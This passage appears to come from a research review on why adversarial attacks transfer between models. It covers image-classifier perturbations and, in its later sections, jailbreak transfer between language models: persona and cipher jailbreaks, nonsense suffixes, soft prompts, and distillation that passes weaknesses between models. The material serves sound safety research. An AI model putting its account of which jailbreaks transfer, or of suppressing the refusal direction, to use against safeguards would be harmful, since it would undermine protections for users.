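| Perturbed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The random labels were almost unrelated to what the photographs visibly showed, so the new classifier must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

The fixed rule makes the test harder because the visible content now perfectly predicts a wrong label. If the rule relabels cats as deer, a classifier that learns what cats look like will label every clean cat "deer". It can label a clean cat correctly only if it has learned the pattern that the attack added to images marked "cat" and ordinary photographs of cats also contain that pattern. An accuracy of 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that many perturbations contain real information about the target class.

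This suggests that attacks may transfer because separately trained models tend to learn the same patterns from the data, so a perturbation that uses those patterns will fool every model that learned them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers of five designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier). Designs that learned more from those images, as measured by their accuracy on clean photographs, were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, but we would expect this relationship if both results depend on shared patterns.

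### Perturbations that teach a new classifier nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can also work without such patterns. A standard attack looks for a perturbed image $x$ with a low loss $L(f, x, t)$, which means that the attacked classifier $f$ confidently assigns it to the wrong class $t$. Nakkiran added a second term for ten other classifiers $f_i$, which had the same design and training data but different random seeds:

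$$L(f, x, t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The second term is low when the other classifiers still give the correct class $y$, so the search favours perturbations that fool $f$ but not the others. Nakkiran tested the results on newly trained classifiers that were not used in the search, then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that changes each class to the next one on the list.

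| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: agreement with the true labels of clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show what the newly trained classifier learned. With the standard attack, it picked up both the invisible patterns and the visible content. With Nakkiran's attack it learned almost only the visible content, together with the wrong labels. (These figures are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When the limit was on the total size of the change, the standard attack transferred 82.5% of the time and Nakkiran's 1.7%.)

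Both attacks fooled the original classifier almost every time, so we can't tell from that success whether a perturbation uses a pattern from the data or a weakness specific to that classifier's weights. Transfer seems to distinguish the two. A new classifier learned something about clean images from the perturbations that transferred, but nothing useful from those that didn't.

Nakkiran also created a task in which blind spots should be the only explanation for adversarial examples. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can solve this task even when every pixel is changed by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

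In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such blind spots exist. They claimed that predictive patterns cause part of the vulnerability, so removing every blind spot would not end it. They also noted that the non-transferring attack fits the relationship they had found across the five designs, since transfer and accuracy on clean images are both very low.

The result also helps to answer another objection. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment in the same discussion, treats the relabelling experiment as a case of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another from its outputs. The new classifier might then recover the attacked classifier's abilities from enough labels that agree with its answers. But the labels in Nakkiran's version also agreed with those answers almost every time, and the new classifier still failed on clean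 images. Agreement is therefore not enough, and something in the perturbations themselves must be useful. Gorton and Lewis attribute even this to superposition. In their view, perturbations carry interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

### How common the blind spots are

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Those trained on non-transferring perturbations reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

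Ordinary perturbations also survived changes to the image far more often than non-transferring ones. The classifier was trained on images that had been randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured, so a pattern it learned from the data should survive these changes. When the same changes were applied to attacked images, 95.1% of the ordinary perturbations still produced the attacker's chosen class, compared with 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. The classifier returned to the correct answer on 85.7% of the images with non-transferring perturbations.

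To estimate how often an ordinary attack finds a blind spot, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked classifier and measured how far a perturbation changed their average output. A score of 1 means that the output changed as much as it typically does between natural images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means that it hardly changed. Among perturbations that fooled the original classifier, the share scoring below 0.1 depended heavily on the strength of the attack:

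| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 brightness levels | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

So a single attack method can appear to exploit blind spots at one strength and shared patterns at another. But the low scores of the weakest attacks are ambiguous, because a weak perturbation might add just enough of a shared pattern to push one classifier over its decision boundary without noticeably affecting the copies. Failure to transfer is better evidence of a blind spot when the attack is strong, as in Nakkiran's experiment.

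### Whether other training methods use the same patterns

All of these classifiers had learned from labelled images (supervised learning). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the invisible patterns would also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each trained network's activations to see how well these separated the classes.

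For training images, they used another method from Ilyas and colleagues. It changes an unrelated image until a classifier's last hidden layer responds as it does to a chosen target image, then gives the result the target's label. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looks like the starting image, and only the invisible patterns match the label. With an adversarially trained classifier, the result visibly resembles the target.

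Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from each set of constructed images by the accuracy from natural ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four training methods was 0.791 for images made with a robust classifier and 0.307 for images made with an ordinary one, although supervised learning alone had given 0.823 for the latter in the original work by Ilyas and colleagues. Li and colleagues concluded that the invisible patterns are shortcuts specific to a training method, and that a "real" feature should be useful under many methods.

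The comparison may underestimate the invisible patterns. In the images made with an ordinary classifier, the most prominent content comes from the unrelated starting image. A supervised network can learn from the labels to ignore that content, but a network trained without labels has no such signal. The low ratio shows that these methods don't pick up the patterns on their own, but the patterns could still contain information about the class.

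One test of transfer avoids this problem by using networks trained on natural images. Attacks transferred easily between three supervised networks with different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when their designs were the same. So an attack may transfer between two supervised classifiers because both learned to predict the same labels. Trying the attack on a network with a different training goal would be a stronger test of whether it acts on something more general.

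### What "feature" means in these experiments

Much of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. Ilyas and colleagues use it for any measurement of the image that correlates with the label. Li and colleagues require more than correlation, since a meaningless mark added to every picture of a dog would also correlate with the label. Neither definition involves the inside of a model, whereas research on activations usually treats a feature as an internal variable. A pattern can predict the label even if a given model has no variable for it.

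Nakkiran objected that the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues is also too broad. For every robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that has the same value on all natural images and differs only on images that never occur. Every data set would therefore have non-robust features, and we could infer nothing about the data from their existence. The relabelling experiment partly avoids this criticism because it shows that real networks learn the patterns and can use them on new photographs.

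It is also unclear whether a feature belongs to the data at all. Ilyas and colleagues used the construction with a robust classifier to make training images that should contain only robust features, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new classifier was right on 42.2% of images under attacks of strength 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a classifier trained normally. But at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained classifier's was 61.6%. They found that most of the successful attacks at that strength changed patterns that retrained copies also used. Their explanation is that the network rebuilt the visible features out of fragile ones, which means that the same images can lead to different features depending on how a model is trained.

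### Robust models as sources of attacks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained (robust) models share more weaknesses than standard ones. They might be expected to share fewer if the training makes them give up fragile patterns. The researchers adversarially trained 36 image classifiers and selected four small designs as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. They then attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

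| Source and target | Target accuracy without attack | Target accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

The last column matters because the robust targets were less accurate to begin with. Even after allowing for this, attacks from robust models transferred best.

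Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted tests with changes this large can exaggerate transfer, because a strong perturbation may simply damage the picture, and then many models will fail for no shared reason. They therefore limited changes to 4/255 and used only images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly.

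Under these conditions, attacks transferred between four robust classifiers of different designs 1.4% to 13.6% of the time, with an average of 5.8%. These rates are low partly because even direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. On average, transferred attacks succeeded about 18% as often as direct attacks on the same target. Attacks generated on a standard ResNet-50 fooled it every time but fooled three other standard classifiers only 2.8% of the time.

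Attacks rarely transferred between models that had the same design but different training. Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and attacks made on the robust model fooled the standard one in 5.6%. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each classifier was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of different robust classifiers partly agreed, but those of standard classifiers had almost nothing in common.

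The most striking figure comes from tests of purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Attacks built through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight others and an undefended classifier. All of these systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had full access to part of each target, and the 80.4% is not comparable with rates for transfer between separate classifiers. The shared classifier can't fully explain the result, though, because attacks built through a simple blurring filter succeeded less than 15% of the time against four of the five most advanced purifiers.

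Together, the two studies are good evidence that robust training causes models to share more weaknesses, though the effect is much smaller for small perturbations.

### From better transfer to meaningful concepts

Awad and colleagues argue that robust models transfer attacks well because they rely on meaningful visual concepts. Their evidence comes from a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. On a picture of an ostrich, it highlighted the head, body and legs for a robust DenseNet, but feather texture and background for a standard one.

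This is weak support. The method shows where in the picture a classifier was sensitive, but a classifier can be sensitive to an ostrich's head without representing heads. The researchers also did not test whether the attacks changed those parts in a way that affected the targets. A simpler explanation is that robust training rules out many of the patterns a model could otherwise use, so models are more likely to end up with the same ones, whether or not those patterns mean anything to people.

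Some of Awad and colleagues' own results show that strong transfer doesn't require robust training. Attacks from a standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced a standard MobileNetV3's accuracy from 73% to 5%, slightly further than attacks from a robust EfficientNet-B0 did. The researchers attribute this to similarities between the two models' designs.

A direct test is to show people the perturbed images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 to perturb pictures of animals. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Perturbations from a standard model didn't move their answers toward the intended category. With the strongest perturbations from a robust model, participants chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.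 When the aim was only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. Blending in a real picture of the intended category, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect.

Perturbations from robust models can contain things that people recognize, which makes Awad and colleagues' interpretation more plausible than their own evidence does. But the strongest perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues used would, if spread evenly over the picture, change each colour value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the maximum of 0.06 in Awad and colleagues' experiments. Perturbations this large may partly turn the picture into one of something else, so a classifier that changes its answer is not clearly making a mistake. Neither study shows that people would notice anything meaningful in the much smaller perturbations that Wang and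 colleagues used.

### Small effects on what people choose

People may be slightly sensitive even to perturbations that look like noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used a more sensitive test than asking people to name a picture in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed participants two perturbed versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a particular class. For example, participants might see two versions of an omelette photograph, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, and be asked which looked more like a cat.

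When the perturbations changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 levels, participants chose the predicted version 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network not used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was statistically reliable across 389 people but small, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.18 (the average departure from chance was 0.18 times the standard deviation across participants). It grew with larger perturbations.

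Asking two different questions about the same pair of images tested whether participants were just picking the more distorted version. Their choice depended on the question, so they were not. Earlier work shows why such controls matter. In the experiments reported in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on things like colour. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answer options.

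Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. In a comparison of attacks built on two kinds of network, participants more often chose the perturbations with more structure along edges, which is a clue about the regularities that matter. But a participant who picked the "cat" version may not have seen anything cat-like in it, and a 2-point shift is far too small to show that people and networks use the same features in the same way.

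### Shared patterns without names

The relabelling experiments show that models can share a pattern, that the pattern can be a real regularity of the data, and that an attack can use it. But the pattern need not match a concept that a person would name, and even if it does, it may be the wrong concept. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as an airplane. Photographs of airplanes usually have a blue background, so the attack might make the picture slightly bluer. It would then transfer to any classifier that associates blue with airplanes. A researcher who knew only that the attack produced the label "airplane" in every model might conclude that it had located the models' shared concept of an airplane.

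Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on patterns that people can't see, an explanation given entirely in human terms will leave out part of what the models use. Training can narrow this gap, since perturbations from robust models are much easier for people to recognize. When Gaziv and colleagues applied such perturbations to pictures of pure noise, participants chose the intended animal 70% of the time. That is the best evidence in these experiments that an attack can act on something close to a human concept, although participants had only nine answers to choose from, and for some animals the perturbed noise often failed to produce a convincing picture.

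## Transfer between models with different internals

If attacks transfer because separately trained classifiers learn the same patterns, transfer rates should measure how similar two classifiers are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) used transfer rates to compare 69 image classifiers. The method doesn't require matching up layers, so it works between designs as different as a convolutional network and a transformer. It can also detect differences between models that give almost the same answers on ordinary photographs.

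### Similarity measured by mutual attack

To compare models A and B, the researchers took the set $X_{AB}$ of images that both classify correctly. They attacked each image $x$ once on A, which gave $x_A$, and once on B, which gave $x_B$, and then tried each attacked image on the other model. The similarity score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}$$

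Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The long expression is the average of the two transfer rates, in per cent, and the small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose attacks built on A fool B 30% of the time, and attacks built on B fool A 10% of the time. The average is 20%, so the score is about 3.0 using natural logarithms. A model compared with itself scores about 4.6 if the attack always works.

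The average doesn't show the direction of transfer. A pair of models with transfer rates of 20% in both directions gets the same score as a pair with rates of 40% and 0%. Rates between standard and robust classifiers can differ greatly between the two directions.

All 69 classifiers were between 79% and 83% accurate on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy could not explain much. Hwang and colleagues described each one by 13 design choices, such as its activation function. They then fitted a regression model to predict how similar two networks were from the choices on which they differed, and scrambled one choice at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or a simpler design called an MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The form of the first layer and the image resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation functions and attention.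 Depth-wise convolution, which saves computation, hardly mattered.

The researchers also sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity. One group contains both ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and Swin-T, a transformer. Both start by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so how pixels enter a network may affect its weaknesses more than the type of layer that follows. But many networks in this group also share the same normalization and activation function, and a regression can't reliably separate the effects of design choices that usually occur together. To isolate the effect of the first layer, someone would have to train the same network twice and change only that layer.

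We can't use the score to test whether models with similar internals have similar weaknesses, because it defines similarity by the weaknesses. Hwang and colleagues argue that the score approximates the difference between two models' decision boundaries by counting the images near which the boundaries are close together. It therefore measures function, and to connect transfer with internal representations, we need a measure of the representations that doesn't involve attacks.

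### Twenty language models compared on harmless prompts

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) used such a measure to compare 20 language models. Seven were from the Llama 3 series, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They argue that jailbreaks transfer mainly because models represent text in similar ways, rather than because of accidents of safety training. An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the measurements in detail.

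The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. These links between neighbours form a graph $G$, and the similarity of two models is the share of links that their graphs have in common:

$$m(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

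If the models agree on an average of $s$ neighbours out of 100, the score is $s/(200-s)$. Two unrelated models would agree on about one neighbour by chance, which gives a score of 0.005. Scores above 0.5, which require agreement on more than two-thirds of the neighbours, were rare.

Rotating or evenly stretching a model's activations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so it doesn't change the score. The two models can also have different numbers of activations and different tokens. Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts so that the models' refusals would not affect the comparison.

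The attacks came from an existing collection of 33 jailbreak types, each applied to 313 harmful requests. Every model answered each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times, for a total of about two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). An attack's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is the highest of the ten scores.

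Repeating each prompt mattered, since the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. But taking the highest score sets a low bar for success, because an attack that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an attack's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Suppose we pick at random one attack $a$ that succeeded on the target, with a score of at least 0.5, and one attack $b$ that failed. Apart from ties, their measure is

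$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(\text{strength of } a \text{ on the source} > \text{strength of } b \text{ on the source}\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means that an attack's strength on the source doesn't predict whether it succeeds on the target, and 1 means that strength separates successes from failures perfectly. The researchers averaged the values for the two directions of transfer. The value measures whether the models rank attacks in a similar order, not how many attacks transfer. It can be near 1 even when the target resists 99% of the attacks, if the few that succeed were the strongest on the source.

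No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was loose across all 190 pairs, as Angell (2026) said in a talk about the work. Transfer between dissimilar models isn't very surprising with this measure, because some jailbreaks may work better than others on almost any model, which alone would make the rankings agree.

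The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that it strengthens with size. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form just 15 pairs. Four of those pairs are within the same family, so a few closely related models could account for much of the pattern.

Family membership also makes it harder to tell whether similarity alone is enough for attacks to transfer. Models from the same family were more similar, and Angell noted that they may share training data or learn from one another's outputs. Their developers probably also gave them similar safety training, which could leave similar gaps.

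An audience member at the talk proposed a counterexample. A Llama model should have almost the same activations on harmless prompts before and after its training to refuse, but it will behave quite differently on harmful ones. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but replied that harmless prompts are an indirect measure, so any correlation with them is more impressive. That is a fair point about the correlation, but the counterexample still means that similarity on harmless prompts could be sufficient only among models that have all had safety training, as these 20 had.

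### Making one model more like another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more similar through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. They developed attacks on the student and tried them on the teacher.

The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Training on harmless data alone can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so the researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals. The data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Any weaknesses the student acquired from the teacher must therefore have come from the teacher's answers to harmless instructions.

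In three pairs, they distilled one model into another from a different family. When they trained Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B, the similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In the other two pairs (Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B), similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

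Transfer rose in all three pairs, only slightly for the smaller models and more for the largest. But we have to be careful about what rose. The researchers took the set $S$ of attacks that were strong on the student, and averaged their success on the teacher:

$$T=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}\text{success of } a \text{ on the teacher}$$

The first version of the test reused the same 10,329 attack prompts. Distillation doesn't change the teacher, so its answers to these prompts stay the same, apart from chance. The average can rise only if different attacks are now strong on the student.

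Suppose 100 attacks are strong on the student at first, and 40 of them also work on the teacher. If distillation leads the student to refuse 30 of the 60 attacks that the teacher resists, 70 strong attacks remain, and transfer rises from 40% to 57%. The attacks are no more effective against the teacher than before, but the student is now a better guide to which ones will work on it.

One of the jailbreaks asks the model to play an amoral character. According to Angell's talk, it worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B and poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the jailbreak too, although the training data included none of Llama's refusals. So distillation can pass on a teacher's resistance to a jailbreak as well as its weaknesses.

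In the second version, the researchers searched for new nonsense suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and tried both sets on the teacher. The suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in every pair, and again the gain was larger for larger models. This is stronger evidence that distillation helps an attacker find weaknesses that the student and teacher share, because the teacher received different attacks, so the improvement doesn't have to come from reclassifying old ones.

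However, distillation also makes a student behave like its teacher, whatever happens to its activations. The 5,120 refusals might also have made the students more cautious, whichever model was the teacher. When someone at the talk asked whether any similar fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Angell said the evidence wasn't enough to tell. A good control would be to train the same student on a different teacher's answers and test its attacks on the original target. If transfer rose just as much, similarity to the target could not be the cause.

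Transfer also didn't perfectly track similarity over the course of training, since similarity jumped early and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it would make the measured similarity only a proxy for whatever makes attacks transfer.

The experiment covers three pairs with one training setting. It is fairly good evidence that a model can acquire some of another model's weaknesses from harmless answers, but much weaker evidence that the similarity of their activations is the reason.

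### Why personas might transfer better than ciphers

Some of the 33 jailbreak types put the request into a persuasive setting in ordinary language, for example by giving the model a character to play. Others disguise the text, for example by removing the vowels or replacing each letter according to a fixed rule. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. They take this as evidence that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

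This resembles the inference from the invented story and spelling attacks in English and Swahili, and it has the same weakness, since a cipher can also fail because the target model can't decode it. In an example from Angell's talk, a model received a harmful request without its vowels, decoded only that the user wanted to control another computer, and gave general advice about logging in remotely. The scoring system gives both irrelevant answers and refusals a 0, so a failure to decode the request counts as a failure to transfer.

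Differences in reading ability could produce a large gap even if two models had exactly the same weakness. For example, both models might give harmful answers to half of the disguised requests they understand, whether the disguise is a persona or a cipher. Both understand every persona prompt, but the source model can decode 80% of the ciphered requests and the target only 20%. Whether the target can decode a request doesn't depend on whether the source can.

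| | Persona | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the source | 50% | 40% |
| Harmful answers from the target | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful answers from the target, among requests it understands | 50% | 50% |

An experimenter who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the cipher depends on a quirk of the source model.

Transfer rates also depend on how often an attack succeeds overall. Angell said that persona attacks were both the most successful and the most transferable, and that ciphers were generally less successful. An attack that rarely works on any model will rarely work on the target, whatever mechanism it uses. A more informative measure would be how much success on the source raises the chance of success on the target. Suppose a cipher works on 5% of all requests to the target, but on 30% of the requests for which it worked on the source. Its transfer rate would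 still be low, but the two models would clearly have something in common.

Some other results don't fit a simple division between shared meaning and individual quirks. The amoral-character jailbreak is a persona attack, but it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Nonsense suffixes have no meaning that a person could read, yet they transferred better when distillation made two models more alike, which suggests that they don't depend only on quirks of the source model. As with images, models may share weaknesses that don't correspond to anything people would recognize.

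Angell suspects that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms, which might be why researchers have not found a single cause. Nonsense suffixes seem to suppress the refusal direction. A persona may instead create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless, and make the model favor helpfulness. Both mechanisms could exist in many models, so we couldn't conclude from a difference in transfer rates that only one is shared.

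We could test the simpler explanation, poor decoding, by first giving each model harmless requests in the same ciphers. We would then compare transfer only for ciphers that both models can follow. If personas still transferred much better, poor decoding could not be the reason, though one developer might have included ciphers in its safety training while another had not. The 20 models all date from 2024, and newer models that decode more reliably would make the comparison easier. Until someone runs this test, the gap between personas and ciphers is weak evidence about shared meaning.

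### Soft prompts between unrelated models

The jailbreaks discussed so far are all text, so the target model receives the same words as the source model, even if it splits them into different tokens. Gupta and colleagues also tested soft prompts, a representation-space attack that uses no words. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input) that an optimization program chooses directly, without requiring them to match any real tokens.

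Gupta and colleagues placed 80 such embeddings before each request and adjusted them to make harmful answers more likely. A soft prompt can be transferred only between models whose embeddings have the same length, so they divided eight models into three groups by embedding length. They optimized five soft prompts for each model, each from a different random starting point, and tested them on the other models in its group with harmful requests not used in the optimization.

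The soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful answers on the other models. Their strength on the source model varied a lot between attempts, and the researchers say this instability limits their conclusions. But the stronger soft prompts also failed to transfer, so weakness on the source model can't explain all the failures.

The comparison with text attacks is less direct. The researchers didn't build text attacks on the same eight models. Instead, they cite earlier work in which suffixes built on another model raised harmful scores on several commercial models by around 24%. The contrast between the two kinds of attack therefore partly reflects different models and methods.

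### Soft prompts between variants of one model

To see whether soft prompts could ever transfer, Gupta and colleagues made a set of closely related models. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different sets of instructions, for up to 800 steps each, and saved a copy every 200 steps. With the original, this gave 13 models with slightly different weights. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source.

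The researchers then compared the models' activations on 100 web texts using two measures. The average cosine compares the two models' activations for the same text, number by number. CKA measures how similar the texts are to one another within each model, then compares the pattern of similarities between the two models. Rotating one model's activations can change the cosine completely but does not affect CKA.

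| | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of one model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Transfer consistently |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Mostly fail |

Some independently developed pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99, almost the same as the variants, but none had a cosine above 0.05. This suggests that soft prompts transfer only when two models use the same coordinates, and that the same relations among texts aren't enough. However, the evidence from CKA is not very strong, because a few directions with very large variation can dominate the measure. Two models can have a high score and still differ in many smaller ways that affect an attack.

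The 13 variants also had nearly the same weights and presumably behaved alike in most respects, so their success with soft prompts doesn't show that the geometry of their activations was the cause. In the first version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues called geometric alignment sufficient for transfer and allowed that other properties might be too. The current version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls it the deciding mechanism. The comparison between variants and unrelated models is consistent with both claims but supports only the more cautious one.

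Fine-tuning also seems to preserve many weaknesses to text attacks. For models derived from Llama 2 7B Chat, *One Leak Away* (2025) used the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned variant. Accuracy was around 75% or higher, even though the predictor was built without that variant.

### The same neighbours in different coordinates

The two studies of language models seem to contradict each other because they use different senses of "shared". Angell and colleagues measured relations between prompts and concluded that jailbreaks transfer because different models share representations. Gupta and colleagues used the cosine, which measures agreement between coordinates, and found almost none between different models' activations for the same text.

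Two models with different internals are like two maps of the same region, one with north at the top and the other with east. Every town has the same nearest neighbours on both maps, and "the town closest to the lake" is the same town on each. "The town ten centimetres from the left edge and five from the top" is a different town on each, although neither map is wrong. A text jailbreak is like the first description, since each model converts it into its own coordinates, while a soft prompt is like the second because it gives the coordinates directly.

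So it's quite possible for a persona attack to transfer from Llama to Gemma while a soft prompt fails.

The maps also differ by more than a rotation. Before distillation, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B shared fewer than half of each prompt's neighbours. That is far more than expected by chance, but a concept could still have different surroundings in the two models.

The studies don't establish whether similar relations help text attacks transfer or only accompany transfer. Models that learn from similar text probably develop both similar functions and similar relations, and distillation increases both similarities because it trains the student on the teacher's answers. To separate the two, someone would have to rearrange the relations inside a model while keeping its answers the same, as Braun and colleagues did in small linear networks. If the answers stayed exactly the same, text jailbreaks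 would transfer just as well despite the lower neighbour score. A high neighbour score would then help predict transfer between ordinarily trained models without causing it.

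## Changing the prompt or its encoding within one model

If an attack works on one request but fails on another within the same model, a difference in coordinates can't be the cause, so researchers can directly compare how the attack changes the activations on each request. They can also keep the request the same and change only its encoding, for example by splitting the text into different tokens.

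### A million combinations of suffix and request

Ball and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between prompts, using Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. On each model, they found 10,000 nonsense suffixes and tried each suffix on the 99 harmful requests not used to find it, a total of 990,000 combinations. Another language model decided which answers were harmful, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its decisions agreed with 98.65% of them.

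To test whether a suffix transfers best to requests that resemble the one it was built on, the researchers measured the similarity of each pair of requests, once with the model's own activations and once with a separate program for comparing sentences. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) change with similarity. The regression also accounted for some suffixes being stronger than others and some requests being easier to attack.

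Similarity explained little of the variance, at most 4.8% when measured using the activations and at most 0.6% when measured using the separate program. The particular suffix and request mattered much more. A suffix built on one harmful topic seems to work about as well on others, but all 100 requests were harmful questions, so it may still depend on the request being harmful.

### Movement along the refusal direction

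Ball and colleagues then examined what the suffixes did to the activations just before the model's answer. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the activations for request $i$ alone, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ the activations after adding suffix $j$, and $\mathbf{r}$ the refusal direction. They measured the request's alignment with refusal,

$$c_i = \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{r},$$

the suffix's push away from refusal,

$$p_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{x}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{r},$$

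and its sideways shift, which is the size of the change at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose a model has two activations and the refusal direction is $(1,0)$. If a request gives the activations $(5,1)$ and a suffix changes them to $(2,5)$, the request's alignment is 5, the suffix's push is 3 and its sideways shift is 4.

The table shows the results of a regression that included all three measurements. Each coefficient is for an increase of one standard deviation, with the other measurements at their averages.

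| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix's push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
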